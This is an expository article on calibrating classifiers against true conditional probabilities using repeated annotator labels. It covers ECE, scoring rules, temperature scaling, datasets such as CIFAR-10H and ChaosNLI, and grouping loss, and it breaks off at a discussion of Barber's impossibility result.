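# Higher-order calibration: using repeated labels to calibrate a classifier against true conditional probabilities

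## Calibration, true conditional probabilities and repeated labels

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a pair of sentences, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers give each class a probability, and people act on those numbers. A dermatologist may skip a biopsy, for example, when a model puts the chance of melanoma at 2%. A classifier is calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80 of every 100 inputs given a probability of 0.8 for a class belong to that class. Calibration describes averages, so a calibrated model can still be far from the right probability for each input. Higher-order calibration measures part of this gap by using several labels for the same input, such as several radiologists' verdicts on one scan. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) worked out the case of two labels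 per input, and *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extended it to any number of labels.

### True conditional probabilities, calibration and groups

A classifier predicts a label y from an input x, which often doesn't fully determine y. In the running example of Ahdritz and colleagues, x is an X-ray scan and y records whether the bone needs a cast. Some scans are ambiguous, and two patients with identical scans can have different labels. The true conditional probability, written f*(x), is the probability of each label given the full input x. With two labels, coded 0 and 1, it is a single number, the probability that y = 1. With more labels, it is a list of probabilities that add up to 1. The value of f*(x) depends on what x contains. Adding the patient's age to the scan gives a different input with its own true conditional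 probability, perhaps nearer to 0 or 1.

Nobody observes f*(x) directly. A dataset contains labels, usually one per input, and a single label of 1 is compatible with any f*(x) above zero.

A model's prediction, f(x), estimates f*(x). With two possible labels, the model is calibrated if, for every value p it outputs, a fraction p of the inputs with f(x) = p have the label 1. Those inputs form a group, meaning a set of inputs that the model, or a chosen partition, does not distinguish. (Papers also write "level set", "equivalence class" or "bin".) In Johnson and colleagues' equivalent definition, a calibrated model gives each input the average of f*(x) over its group. If a group consists of two equally common scans with f*(x) of 0.3 and 0.7, the calibrated prediction for both is 0.5.

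With more than two classes, the strict definition applies to the whole list of predicted probabilities. Among inputs with the prediction (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), the three classes should occur in those proportions. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) used a weaker version, now the most common, which requires only that the class with the highest probability be correct as often as that probability implies.

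### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. A model may never output the same probability twice, so computing the ECE requires grouping similar predictions into bins. The ECE is then the average absolute difference between each bin's mean predicted probability and its share of correct answers, weighted by the number of items in each bin.

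*Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives an example with nine items, three classes (cat, dog and toad) and five bins of equal width. The two lowest bins are empty, and the other three are as follows.

| Bin | Highest predicted probabilities | Average | Share correct | Gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.58, 0.51 (wrong) | 0.545 | 0.5 | 0.045 | 2/9 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.78, 0.70, 0.64, 0.63 (wrong) | 0.6875 | 0.75 | 0.0625 | 4/9 |
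| 0.8–1.0 | 0.92 (wrong), 0.85, 0.83 | 0.867 | 0.667 | 0.2 | 3/9 |

The ECE is 2/9 × 0.045 + 4/9 × 0.0625 + 3/9 × 0.2, or about 0.104. Most of it comes from the top bin, where the model is overconfident.

The result depends heavily on the bins. With ten bins instead of five, the same nine predictions give an ECE of about 0.176, largely because the wrong answer at 0.92 is now alone in its bin and contributes 0.102. Wide bins instead lower the ECE, because overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel out. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proves that binning a model's outputs lowers its calibration error, so with plenty of data a binned ECE tends to understate the true figure. Two ECE values are comparable only when they use the same bins and similar numbers of items.

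A low ECE also does not make a model useful. In Pavlovic's example, a model that outputs "cat" with probability 0.7 for each of ten pictures has an ECE of zero because seven of the pictures are cats.

### Proper scoring rules

Researchers therefore report scoring rules alongside ECE. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a prediction based on the label that occurred. It is strictly proper if only the true distribution minimises the expected penalty. Two strictly proper rules are common in the literature. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed label. The Brier score, in the form used in *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026), is the sum over all classes of the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for the observed class and 0 for the rest.

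A line of algebra shows why the true distribution wins. Take two labels, let q be the true probability of label 1 and p the prediction, and count the squared error for label 1 only (the full Brier score is twice this). The expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not involve p, and (p − q)² is zero only at p = q. If q is 0.7, the expected loss is 0.21 for a prediction of 0.7 and 0.25 for a prediction of 0.9. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) sets out the same split for log loss. Its expected value is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and p, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when they are equal, plus the Shannon entropy of q, which does not depend on p. In the same example, the expected log losses are 0.611 and 0.765. Under either loss, no model can get below the fixed term on average, because the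 label itself varies.

Training with log loss on one label per input therefore moves a model's predictions toward f*(x). How close they get depends on the data and the model.

### Post-hoc calibration

Many networks are poorly calibrated even in the ordinary sense. Guo and colleagues typically measured ECEs between 4% and 10%, and measured 16.5% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Post-hoc calibration uses held-out data to adjust a trained model's outputs without retraining it.

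Temperature scaling divides a network's logits, the raw scores it converts into probabilities, by a single number T. A T above 1 makes the probabilities more equal, a T below 1 moves them further apart, and neither changes the top class. One picks the T with the lowest log loss on the held-out data. For the 110-layer network, this cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

For two classes, Platt scaling fits a logistic regression on the held-out data, with the logit z as input. The new probability is σ(az + b), where a and b are the fitted parameters and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Temperature scaling is the special case where b = 0 and a = 1/T.

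Histogram binning sorts the held-out predictions into bins and replaces every prediction in a bin with the frequency of the label there. It assumes nothing about the form of the miscalibration, but it discards all differences between predictions in the same bin, which can greatly reduce accuracy. Resin re-examined a multiclass version on CIFAR-100 and found that it removed over 90% of the miscalibration component of the Brier score, while accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3%.

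### Repeated labels and k-snapshots

All of these methods ordinarily use one label per input, but some tasks offer more. A crowdsourcing platform can show the same item to many workers, and a hospital can have a panel of experts read the same scan. Ahdritz and colleagues add the case of an engineer who trains a small student model to imitate a large teacher model and can sample the teacher on the same input as often as needed. In that case, f*(x) is the teacher's output distribution, whether or not it is accurate.

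Other labels cannot be repeated. A patient's outcome occurs only once, and asking a second doctor to predict it does not produce another outcome. Ahdritz and colleagues name health outcomes as a limit of their method. Even where labels can be repeated, Kohli (2026) notes in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* that most language benchmarks collect only three to five per item.

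A k-snapshot is a set of k labels for one input x, each drawn independently from f*(x). If f*(x) gives label 1 a probability of 0.7, a 2-snapshot contains two 1s with probability 0.49, two 0s with probability 0.09, and one of each with probability 0.42. The order of the labels carries no information, so a snapshot can be recorded as the count of each label. With two possible labels, there are only k + 1 different snapshots.

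The independence condition means that, once the input x is known, one of its labels gives no further information about another. This fails if annotators confer, or if a worker sees earlier votes or labels the same input twice from memory. A fixed panel may not meet the definition either. If the same three doctors read every scan, each doctor's labels follow that doctor's habits, whereas the definition requires three draws from one common distribution.

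Within a group, by contrast, labels for the same input usually depend on each other, as Johnson and colleagues point out. In the group where half the scans have an f*(x) of 0.3 and half have 0.7, a first label of 1 makes it more likely that the scan belongs to the 0.7 half. This raises the probability that the second label is 1 from 0.5 to 0.58.

### CIFAR-10H, CIFAR-10N and ChaosNLI

Much of the experimental work relies on three public datasets. Two build on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues recruited 2,571 online workers to relabel its 10,000 test images. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, has 511,400 labels, with between 47 and 63 per image and an average of 51. Each worker labelled 200 images, and the researchers excluded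 14 workers who did badly on obvious images inserted as checks. They chose CIFAR-10 partly because its images are low-resolution. People make few errors on sharp photographs of clearly distinct objects, so fifty labels for such a photograph would mostly agree.

CIFAR-10N covers the 50,000 training images instead. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, collected labels from three workers for each image, and all three agreed on 60.27% of the images. They treat CIFAR-10's official class for each image as correct. By that standard, a single worker's label is wrong 17% to 18% of the time, and the majority label is wrong 9% of the time. Three labels give little information about the label distribution of one image, but pooling labels over large groups of images gives a good deal more.

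*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) presents ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 labels for each of 4,645 items. For 3,113 of these items, annotators read a context and a statement and decided whether the statement was definitely correct (entailment), definitely incorrect (contradiction) or neither (neutral). For the other 1,532, they chose which of two hypotheses better explained how a short story got from its beginning to its end. The 3,113 items come from two older datasets, SNLI and MNLI, and the researchers deliberately chose items on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed, so average disagreement in this part of ChaosNLI is higher than in ordinary data.

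Carelessness does not seem to explain the disagreement. Workers had to pass tests on near-unanimous items before and during the job, and when a separate set of annotators supplied another 100 labels per item for samples of 200 items, the new label distributions nearly matched the originals. The Jensen–Shannon distance between them, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1, was between 0.04 and 0.07. The best language model of the time was more than 0.2 from the human distributions.

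### Three things a model can be calibrated to

When each item has several labels, we have to choose what the model's probabilities should match. Suppose a blurred picture shows a truck, and 60% of annotators would call it an automobile and 40% a truck. The percentages are invented, but Wei and colleagues found that workers confused these two classes far more often than others. The right probability for "truck" depends on whether the target is the annotators' labels or the true class.

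| Target | Meaning | Probability of "truck" |
|---|---|---|
| Majority-vote label | The single label that most annotators gave | 0 |
| Annotator distribution | The probability that a randomly chosen annotator gives each label | 0.4 |
| True class | An unobserved correct label that annotators report with errors | 1 |

The last entry assumes that the pixels are enough, in principle, to identify the truck. If they are not, the probability of the true class given the image is below 1.

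The appropriate target depends on what disagreement between annotators means in the task. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, treat disagreement as part of the task. Experts differ over a skin lesion for legitimate reasons, so the classifier should predict the annotator distribution, and the majority vote is a misleading substitute. The annotators' labels are then the outcome, and f*(x) equals the annotator distribution. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, treat the labels as fallible reports of a single yes-or-no fact, which is their target. Both positions seem right for some tasks. Whether an X-ray shows a broken bone doesn't depend on what the annotators think, but there may be no fact beyond usage about whether one sentence implies another.

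The annotator distribution also depends on who the annotators are and what instructions they receive, so a model calibrated to one population need not be calibrated to another. One ChaosNLI item describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, with the statement that she is listening to music. Three of the five original annotators chose entailment, but 93 of the 100 later ones chose neutral. If each original annotator had a 7% chance of choosing entailment, three or more of the five would have chosen it in about 3 cases in 1,000. Chance could produce such a reversal in a large dataset, particularly when researchers select items with close votes, but so could a different pool of workers or different instructions. Nie and colleagues found that the majority label changed in 25% of their SNLI items and 32% of their MNLI items.

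## Calibrating to the distribution of labels rather than the majority vote

Many datasets keep only the majority vote for each item, even where several people labelled it, and post-hoc calibration usually treats that vote as the correct answer. Suppose 60% of annotators would call each picture in a group an automobile and 40% would call it a truck. If fifty people label each picture, the majority label is nearly always "automobile", so a method that matches probabilities to majority labels will push the model's probability for "automobile" toward 1. That is about right as a forecast of the majority vote, but more than 30 points too high as a forecast of a randomly chosen annotator's answer. Testing the model on more majority votes won't expose the error, because its probabilities match those votes well.

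### Two versions of the expected calibration error

Tao and colleagues measured this error with two versions of the ECE. The vote ECE compares the model's highest probability with how often its top class is the majority-vote label. The annotator ECE compares it with how often the top class matches a label drawn at random from the item's annotator distribution. To estimate the annotator ECE, they drew 100 labels per item, computed an ECE for each round of draws and averaged the results. If the annotator ECE is zero, a random annotator agrees with the model 70% of the time among items where the model gives its top class a probability of 0.7.

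Tao and colleagues use a toy example with three clusters of points in a plane. All annotators put the left cluster in class 0 and the right cluster in class 2, but for the middle cluster, 70% choose class 1 and 30% choose class 2. The majority label in the middle is therefore always class 1. The researchers trained a small network on majority labels and calibrated it on held-out majority labels, with these results.

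| | Vote ECE | Annotator ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Before calibration | 3.25% | 6.26% |
| Temperature scaling | 1.11% | 9.64% |
| Platt scaling | 0.68% | 9.70% |
| Histogram binning | 1.32% | 9.65% |

All three methods improved the vote ECE but worsened the annotator ECE. If the clusters are equally large, a model that is certain of the majority label everywhere has an annotator ECE of 10%, because its confidence is off by 0.3 on a third of the points. Calibration brought the network's annotator ECE close to this value.

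### Why the fitted temperature is too low

Temperature scaling gave T = 0.62 in the toy example, which made the network more confident. If the network gives a point in the middle cluster a probability of 0.9 for class 1 and 0.1 for class 2, the log loss on the majority label keeps falling as the probability of class 1 approaches 1, so lowering T always reduces the loss on this point. But the log loss averaged over the annotators' labels is lowest when the probability of class 1 is 0.7, which requires a T of about 2.6.

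The first proposition in Tao and colleagues' paper generalises this. It assumes that a cluster of ambiguous items all have the same majority class, that a share q of annotators choose that class, and that the model already gives it a probability above q. Under these assumptions, the T fitted to majority votes is lower than the T fitted to the annotator distribution. Both can be above 1, since most networks start out overconfident. For a 50-layer image network (ResNet-50) on CIFAR-10H, T was 2.03 when fitted to majority votes and 3.18 when fitted to the annotator distribution.

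A line of algebra gives the same result under a weaker assumption. Write β for 1/T, z for the logits and t for the target, which is either the majority label (a 1 for that class and 0 for the rest) or the annotator distribution. The log loss on one item is

log Σ exp(βz_k) − β Σ t_k z_k.

Only the last term depends on the target, so switching from the annotator distribution to the vote subtracts β times a gap from the loss. The gap is the logit of the majority class minus the average logit weighted by the annotators' choices, and it is never negative when the model ranks the majority class first. If the average gap over the calibration set is positive, the switch lowers the loss more at higher β. Because the loss is convex in β, the best β then rises and the best T falls, whether or not the model is overconfident.

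The second proposition states that a model's error on a single item does not shrink, on average, as the entropy of the annotators' labels rises. The error is the absolute difference between the model's top probability and the share of annotators who chose that class. The proposition assumes that the model's confidence is roughly unrelated to entropy and that the majority share falls as entropy rises, so confidence stays about the same while the share it should match goes down. The first assumption is doubtful because models are often less confident on items that people find hard, which narrows the gap. The pattern still held in the data. On CIFAR-10H, the error after temperature scaling rose from about 2% on nearly unanimous images to about 18% on the most disputed ones. On ChaosNLI, where almost every item is disputed, it was between 19% and 25%.

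Neither proposition is a theorem about the ECE of a whole dataset, where overconfidence on some items can offset underconfidence on others.

### Fitting a calibrator to annotators' labels

The obvious remedy is to keep the calibration method and change the target. Tao and colleagues' soft-label temperature scaling works as follows. Run the trained model on a held-out set of n items and store the logits. For each item, compute π_k, the share of annotators who chose class k. Then find the T that minimises

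L(T) = −(1/n) Σ_i Σ_k π_k(x_i) log p_k(x_i; T),

where p(x; T) is the model's output after dividing its logits by T. Up to a constant, L(T) is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the annotator distribution to the model's output. Since log loss is strictly proper, the target is right, but a single T usually cannot make the output equal π on every item.

The Monte Carlo version replaces the shares with S labels drawn from each item's annotations and minimises the average log loss on those labels. It suits datasets that store individual answers, and S can be as small as 1.

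Dirichlet-Soft uses the same loss with a more flexible adjustment. It replaces the logits z with Wz + b, where W is a K-by-K matrix for K classes and b is a list of K offsets. A penalty on large values limits overfitting. With ten classes, it has 110 parameters, compared with one for temperature scaling. It can learn that annotators often choose "truck" when the model predicts "automobile". Dirichlet-Hard is the same adjustment fitted to majority votes, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the target.

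The last method, LS-TS (label-smooth temperature scaling), is for datasets that have only majority votes. It estimates the amount of disagreement from the model's predicted probabilities. Let ε be the average, over the calibration set, of 1 minus the probability the model assigns to the majority class. LS-TS then applies ordinary label smoothing, spreading a share ε of each majority label evenly over all K classes, and fits T to the smoothed labels. If ε is 0.2 and there are ten classes, the target is 0.82 for the majority class and 0.02 for each of the others.

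### Why one random label per item is enough

The Monte Carlo version with S = 1 uses one randomly drawn label per item, and its expected loss equals the loss for the full distribution. If the drawn label is written as a list y, with a 1 for the class drawn and 0 for the rest, the log loss is −Σ y_k log p_k, which is linear in y. The expected value of y_k is π_k, the probability of drawing class k, so the expected loss is −Σ π_k log p_k for every prediction p.

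For example, suppose 70% of annotators choose class 1 and the model gives it probability 0.8. The log loss is 0.223 if the drawn label is class 1 and 1.609 otherwise. The average is 0.7 × 0.223 + 0.3 × 1.609 = 0.639, which equals the loss against the full distribution. The average Brier score against a drawn label differs from the Brier score against the full distribution only by an amount that does not depend on the prediction p, so the same prediction minimizes both.

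A single label is noisy, but a calibrator with few parameters averages the noise over thousands of items. With one label for each of 5,000 CIFAR-10H images, Tao and colleagues obtained a T of 3.174 for ResNet-50, with a standard deviation of 0.041 over five sets of draws. With 200 labels per image, T was 3.178 with a standard deviation of 0.003, and with the full distribution it was 3.180. The standard deviation fell by a factor of about 14, the square root of 200, as expected if T varied only because the labels were drawn at random. The annotator ECE was between 1.51% and 1.53% in every case.

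First-order calibration concerns only how often each label occurs within a group, and one random label per item is enough to estimate this. Achieving or checking it therefore does not require repeated labels.

Each label must come from a randomly chosen member of the population whose answers we want to predict. If one person labels the whole calibration set, the model will be calibrated to that person's answers.

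### Why a majority vote is not a random label

A majority vote is also a single label per item, but it would not do as well, because the chance that the vote favours a class is not the share of annotators who choose it. If each annotator independently says "automobile" with probability 0.6, the majority does so with the following probabilities.

| Annotators per item | Probability that the majority says "automobile" |
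|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.68 |
| 51 | 0.93 |

A calibrator fitted to the majority vote of 51 people learns the 0.93. With one annotator, the vote is a single random label, so the problem disappears. Consistent with this, Tao and colleagues found on CIFAR-10H that the annotator ECE of ordinary temperature scaling got worse as they raised the number of annotations per image from 1 to 50.

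Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, calculated the size of this distortion for a simple case in which m annotators give independent yes-or-no labels that follow the same logistic model. Given enough items, logistic regression on all the individual labels recovers the correct weights for any m. Fitting it to majority votes instead gives weights that point in the right direction but are too large, by a factor that grows in proportion to √m. In the table above, 51 annotators raise the logit from 0.41 to about 2.5, roughly sixfold, and √51 is about 7.

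They also proved that no method can recover the correct scale from votes alone. If we know neither the number of annotators nor the exact form of the curve from logits to probabilities, then a small panel of confident annotators and a large panel of hesitant ones can produce votes with the same distribution. A method such as LS-TS must therefore rely on an assumption to estimate how much annotators disagree. LS-TS assumes that the model's uncertainty matches the annotators'.

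Majority votes do have one advantage in this theory when the logistic model is wrong. The vote-based estimate of the direction, which determines the predicted class, keeps improving as m grows, while the estimate from individual labels stops improving. Someone who needs only the predicted class may reasonably prefer the votes.

### Results on CIFAR-10H and ChaosNLI

Tao and colleagues tested two image networks (ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16) on CIFAR-10H and two language models (RoBERTa-Large and DeBERTa-v3) on ChaosNLI. Each time, they calibrated on half the items and tested on the rest. The table gives the annotator ECE in per cent.

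| Method | Fitted to | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.97 | 4.99 | 27.79 | 35.97 |
| Temperature scaling | Votes | 4.29 | 4.48 | 10.55 | 11.63 |
| Dirichlet-Hard | Votes | 4.46 | 4.70 | 11.55 | 12.69 |
| LS-TS | Smoothed votes | 1.57 | 2.37 | 4.16 | 2.65 |
| Soft-label temperature scaling | Annotator distribution | 1.51 | 0.85 | 3.22 | 3.45 |
| Monte Carlo, S = 1 | One random label | 1.45 | 0.81 | 2.82 | 3.20 |
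| Dirichlet-Soft | Annotator distribution | 1.25 | 0.72 | 2.57 | 3.19 |

Dirichlet-Hard is far more flexible than temperature scaling but did slightly worse on all four models. Fitting temperature scaling's single parameter to annotators' labels instead of the majority vote cut the error by about two thirds or more. The vote-based method's error stayed flat as the calibration set grew, while the methods fitted to annotators' labels got below 2% error on CIFAR-10H with about 250 images.

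The gain appears more modest when measured by log loss. Differences in log loss between methods are differences in Kullback–Leibler divergence from the annotator distribution, because the entropy term is the same for all of them. For RoBERTa, the log loss was 1.384 before calibration, 0.886 after ordinary temperature scaling on majority votes, 0.862 after the soft-label version and 0.839 after Dirichlet-Soft. The vote-based method achieved about nine tenths of the total improvement. For ResNet-50, the corresponding losses were 0.692, 0.363, 0.293 and 0.271, and the vote-based method achieved a little under four fifths of the improvement. Calibrating to the majority vote harms average calibration much more than it harms the fit on individual items, where a single temperature cannot correct most of the remaining mismatch.

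A method with a low annotator ECE can still fit worse than another method. Tao and colleagues also tried isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from the model's top probability to the share of annotators who chose that class. It had the lowest annotator ECE of any method on ResNet-50, at 0.72%. On RoBERTa, its annotator ECE was 2.65%, but its log loss of 0.934 was worse than that of temperature scaling on votes.

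The paper's other two datasets are photographs of skin lesions with synthetic annotations. The larger one, ISIC 2019, had no public record of how several dermatologists read each image, so Tao and colleagues generated labels from a table of error rates based on published agreement between dermatologists. For example, an image officially diagnosed as melanoma gets the label "melanoma" with probability 0.73 and "mole" with probability 0.14. On this dataset, Dirichlet-Soft cut the annotator ECE of one network from 18.7% to 8.4%.

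These experiments show little about real dermatologists. Every melanoma has the same label distribution, however clear or unclear the photograph. The annotators are also simulated as people who report a known diagnosis with errors, and in that situation one might prefer to predict the diagnosis. The skin images do show the weakness of LS-TS. One network's uncertainty was a poor guide to the simulated disagreement, and LS-TS reduced the error only from 17.0% to 15.5%, while soft-label temperature scaling reduced it to 7.1%.

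### Other measurements of the same gap

Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, compared temperatures fitted to single labels and to annotator distributions for three image networks on CIFAR-10H and three language models on each of two parts of ChaosNLI. The temperature fitted to annotator distributions was higher in all nine cases. On CIFAR-10H, it was about 1.3 times the single-label temperature and improved the Brier score against the annotator distribution by only 0.002 to 0.003. On ChaosNLI, it was roughly 2 to 3.5 times as high and improved the score by 0.045 to 0.134. Isotonic regression gave similar gaps.

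The language figures probably overstate the effect of changing the calibration target. Dogah fitted the single-label temperature on a separate validation set and the label-distribution temperature on ChaosNLI items. Nie and colleagues chose those items because annotators disagreed about them, so the two temperatures may differ partly because the items differ. Tao and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same calibration items for both targets.

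Calibrating to the majority vote can also move a model's predictions further from the annotators' labels. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) reports that temperature scaling reduced one model's ECE against the majority vote from 0.193 to 0.079 but raised a measure of its divergence from the annotators' labels from 0.490 to 0.528. Both measures improved for some other models in the study.

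### The dispute over the target

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, argued that researchers should not compute the usual ECE on disputed items. Their main argument uses a hypothetical oracle that outputs the exact share of annotators who chose each class. On the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, this oracle has a worse ECE than RoBERTa. Its top class is always the majority-vote label, so its accuracy is 100%, but its average confidence is only about 75%, which gives it an ECE of 0.25. RoBERTa had an ECE of 0.14, or 0.03 after temperature scaling.

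They proposed to compare distributions item by item instead, using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the annotators' shares. On this measure, temperature scaling helped RoBERTa much less, reducing the average distance from 0.26 to 0.22. It improved the worst predictions but left fewer predictions that were almost exactly right.

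According to Tao and colleagues, the objection shows that ECE is ill-defined when annotators disagree, because there is no unique correct label to compare with. They keep the ECE but compare the model's confidence with how often a random annotator agrees with its answer. This annotator ECE is still meaningful to a user who sees one annotator's answer at a time. The oracle is calibrated by this measure, because when it outputs 0.7, a random annotator agrees with it 70% of the time. They also report log loss and the Brier score to cover the rest of the distribution.

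This is a fair answer to the oracle example, but it leaves the demand for accuracy on each item unmet.

Suppose half the items in a group have an annotator share of 0.3 and the other half have 0.7. Predicting 0.5 for every item gives an annotator ECE of zero, but the total variation distance is 0.2 on each item. The distance is the stricter measure, but measuring it accurately takes many labels per item. When annotators are evenly split on an item, even a perfect prediction has an average measured distance of about 0.19 with five labels, compared with 0.04 with 100.

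Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, go further and argue that where annotators legitimately disagree, "the annotation distribution is the ground truth". They trained small classifiers on majority votes and on full distributions. Training on distributions reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the annotators by 32% on a disputed subset of CIFAR-10H, 16% on a politeness dataset and 13% on ChaosNLI, with equal or better accuracy. (The paper gives 32% as the average, but its own table supports that figure only for CIFAR-10H.)

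These results show that a model learns the annotator distribution better when it trains on it. They can't show that the distribution is the right target, because the divergence is measured against that distribution. The argument depends on the disagreement being legitimate, and the experiments offer no way to separate legitimate disagreement from error. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* that an ECE near zero shows a match with the chosen target, not that the target is correct. In some settings, the majority vote is a sensible target. For example, if a hospital acts on the majority verdict of three radiologists, that verdict is the outcome to predict.

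### Training on label distributions

Models trained on annotators' labels might do better because relabelling corrects mistakes in the original data. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) separated this effect from that of training on label distributions. They had about six people relabel each image of a digit, then trained small networks on the original labels, the new majority labels or the new distributions. Each annotator answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits, so one person could spread an answer over several classes.

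On handwritten digits that annotators disagreed about, the divergence of one network (LeNet) from the human labels was 2.21 with the original labels, 1.66 with the new majority labels and 0.67 with the distributions, so most of the gain came from the distributions. On images they agreed on, all three divergences were close to 0.18. The main experiments use only digits and small networks. Pavlovic and colleagues mention early results on other data that suggest a similar pattern, but warn against assuming the same for natural images or language.

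Matching the distribution of labels may not require retraining. Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, studied how severe people judge cyberbullying comments to be. All five annotators agreed on only 4.1% of the comments. Post-hoc calibration to the annotators' labels captured most of the improvement in matching their distribution, and training on distributions added a small gain. The same held for datasets on abuse and irony. On the irony data, a model that predicted the distribution matched both men's and women's judgments better than one trained on majority votes. The gap between the groups remained, because a shared model gives only one distribution for each comment.

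## What one label per item cannot show

One label per item is enough to check calibration, but not to show how far a calibrated model is from f*(x) on individual inputs. Ahdritz and colleagues explain why with their X-ray task. Suppose a model gives each scan in a large group a 50% chance of needing a cast, and half of the patients do need one. Every scan could be ambiguous, with f*(x) = 0.5. Or half the scans could certainly call for a cast and half certainly not, but the model fails to tell them apart. The labels in the two cases would be as follows:

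| Labels | Ambiguous group | Clear-cut group |
|---|---|---|
| Single label 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Single label 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Pair 00 | 25% | 50% |
| Pair 01 | 25% | 0% |
| Pair 10 | 25% | 0% |
| Pair 11 | 25% | 50% |

If each scan has only one label, the labels look like tosses of a fair coin in both groups, and collecting more scans doesn't help. Two independent labels per scan quickly distinguish the groups, because the labels disagree half the time in the ambiguous group and never in the clear-cut one.

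The model is equally uncertain in both groups, but for different reasons. In the ambiguous group, the uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning it would remain even if we knew f*(x), because the label itself varies. In the clear-cut group, it is epistemic, meaning it comes from the model's failure to learn f*(x). A better model could make better predictions from the same scans only in the clear-cut group.

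### Calibration error and grouping loss

The two groups differ in one term of the model's squared error. Let s be the prediction for a group and c the average of f*(x) over the group. For a single input,

(s − f*)² = (s − c)² + 2(s − c)(c − f*) + (c − f*)².

Within the group, s − c is constant and c − f* averages to zero, so the middle term disappears when we take the average. Averaging over all groups gives

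E[(s − f*)²] = E[(s − c)²] + E[(c − f*)²].

The first term on the right is the squared calibration error. The second is the grouping loss, the variance of f*(x) within groups. Measuring the error against labels instead of f*(x) adds the irreducible loss, the average of f*(1 − f*).

| | Ambiguous group | Clear-cut group |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Grouping loss | 0 | 0.25 |
| Irreducible loss | 0.25 | 0 |
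| Squared error against labels | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Single labels let us estimate the total and the calibration error, and therefore the sum of the other two terms, but not either term separately. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, point out that a classifier with a Brier score of 0.15 may be close to the best possible or far from it, depending on the irreducible loss. High accuracy doesn't show that a calibrated model's probabilities are correct either. They can all be wrong and still fall on the same side of 0.5 as the true probabilities, in which case the model makes the best possible decisions.

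Post-hoc calibration does not solve this problem. With two classes, temperature scaling and Platt scaling change the predicted probability for each group but not which inputs belong to it, so the grouping loss stays the same. Histogram binning merges groups and can increase the loss.

### A lower bound from single labels

We can measure part of the grouping loss with single labels if we can split a group by its inputs. Suppose a model predicts 0.7 for a group, and the label 1 occurs 60% of the time in one half of the input space and 80% in the other. If the halves are equally common, f*(x) has a variance of at least 0.01 within the group. The full variance also includes the variance inside each half, which we can't determine from the labels. It could be anything from 0.01 to 0.21, reaching 0.21 if every f*(x) is 0 or 1.

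Perez-Lebel and colleagues turned this into an estimator. They sort predictions into bins and, within each bin, use half the data to fit a decision tree that separates regions with different label frequencies. The tree takes the network's last internal representation of the input rather than raw pixels or words. They then use the other half of the data to estimate the label frequency in each region.

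The estimator subtracts two sources of variance that would otherwise make the estimate too high. The first is sampling noise. Even if f*(x) = 0.5 for all ten items in a region, their observed frequency has a variance of 0.025. The second comes from binning, which groups inputs with different predictions and so adds variance that the original model did not have.

Most of the 15 image networks tested on ImageNet-R had substantial grouping loss, and recalibration did not remove it. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of objects that the networks had learned mostly from photographs. After recalibration, ConvNeXt Tiny was well calibrated on average but strongly overconfident in one part of the input space and underconfident in another. On ordinary ImageNet images, there was little or no estimated grouping loss. A language model that sorted questions by topic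 also had grouping loss on topics it had not seen in training, but there was no evidence of any on familiar topics.

A high estimate is good evidence that a model's individual probabilities are wrong, but a low one is weak evidence that they are right, since the tree may have missed the feature that matters. In the X-ray example, a tree that could separate the clear-cut scans would detect the whole grouping loss of 0.25, while a tree that could not would return zero, the same as for the ambiguous group. Perez-Lebel and colleagues give no upper bound, and they mention several labels per item as a special case in which f*(x) is easier to estimate.

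### Barber's impossibility result

The lack of an upper bound reflects a general limit. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, asked whether an algorithm could give a confidence interval for f*(x) that is valid for every distribution of inputs and labels. The algorithm sees n independent items with one binary label each, then a new input x, and its interval must contain f*(x) with probability at least 1 − α. This requirement is mild in one respect, because the probability is averaged over new inputs and the interval may fail often for some kinds of input.

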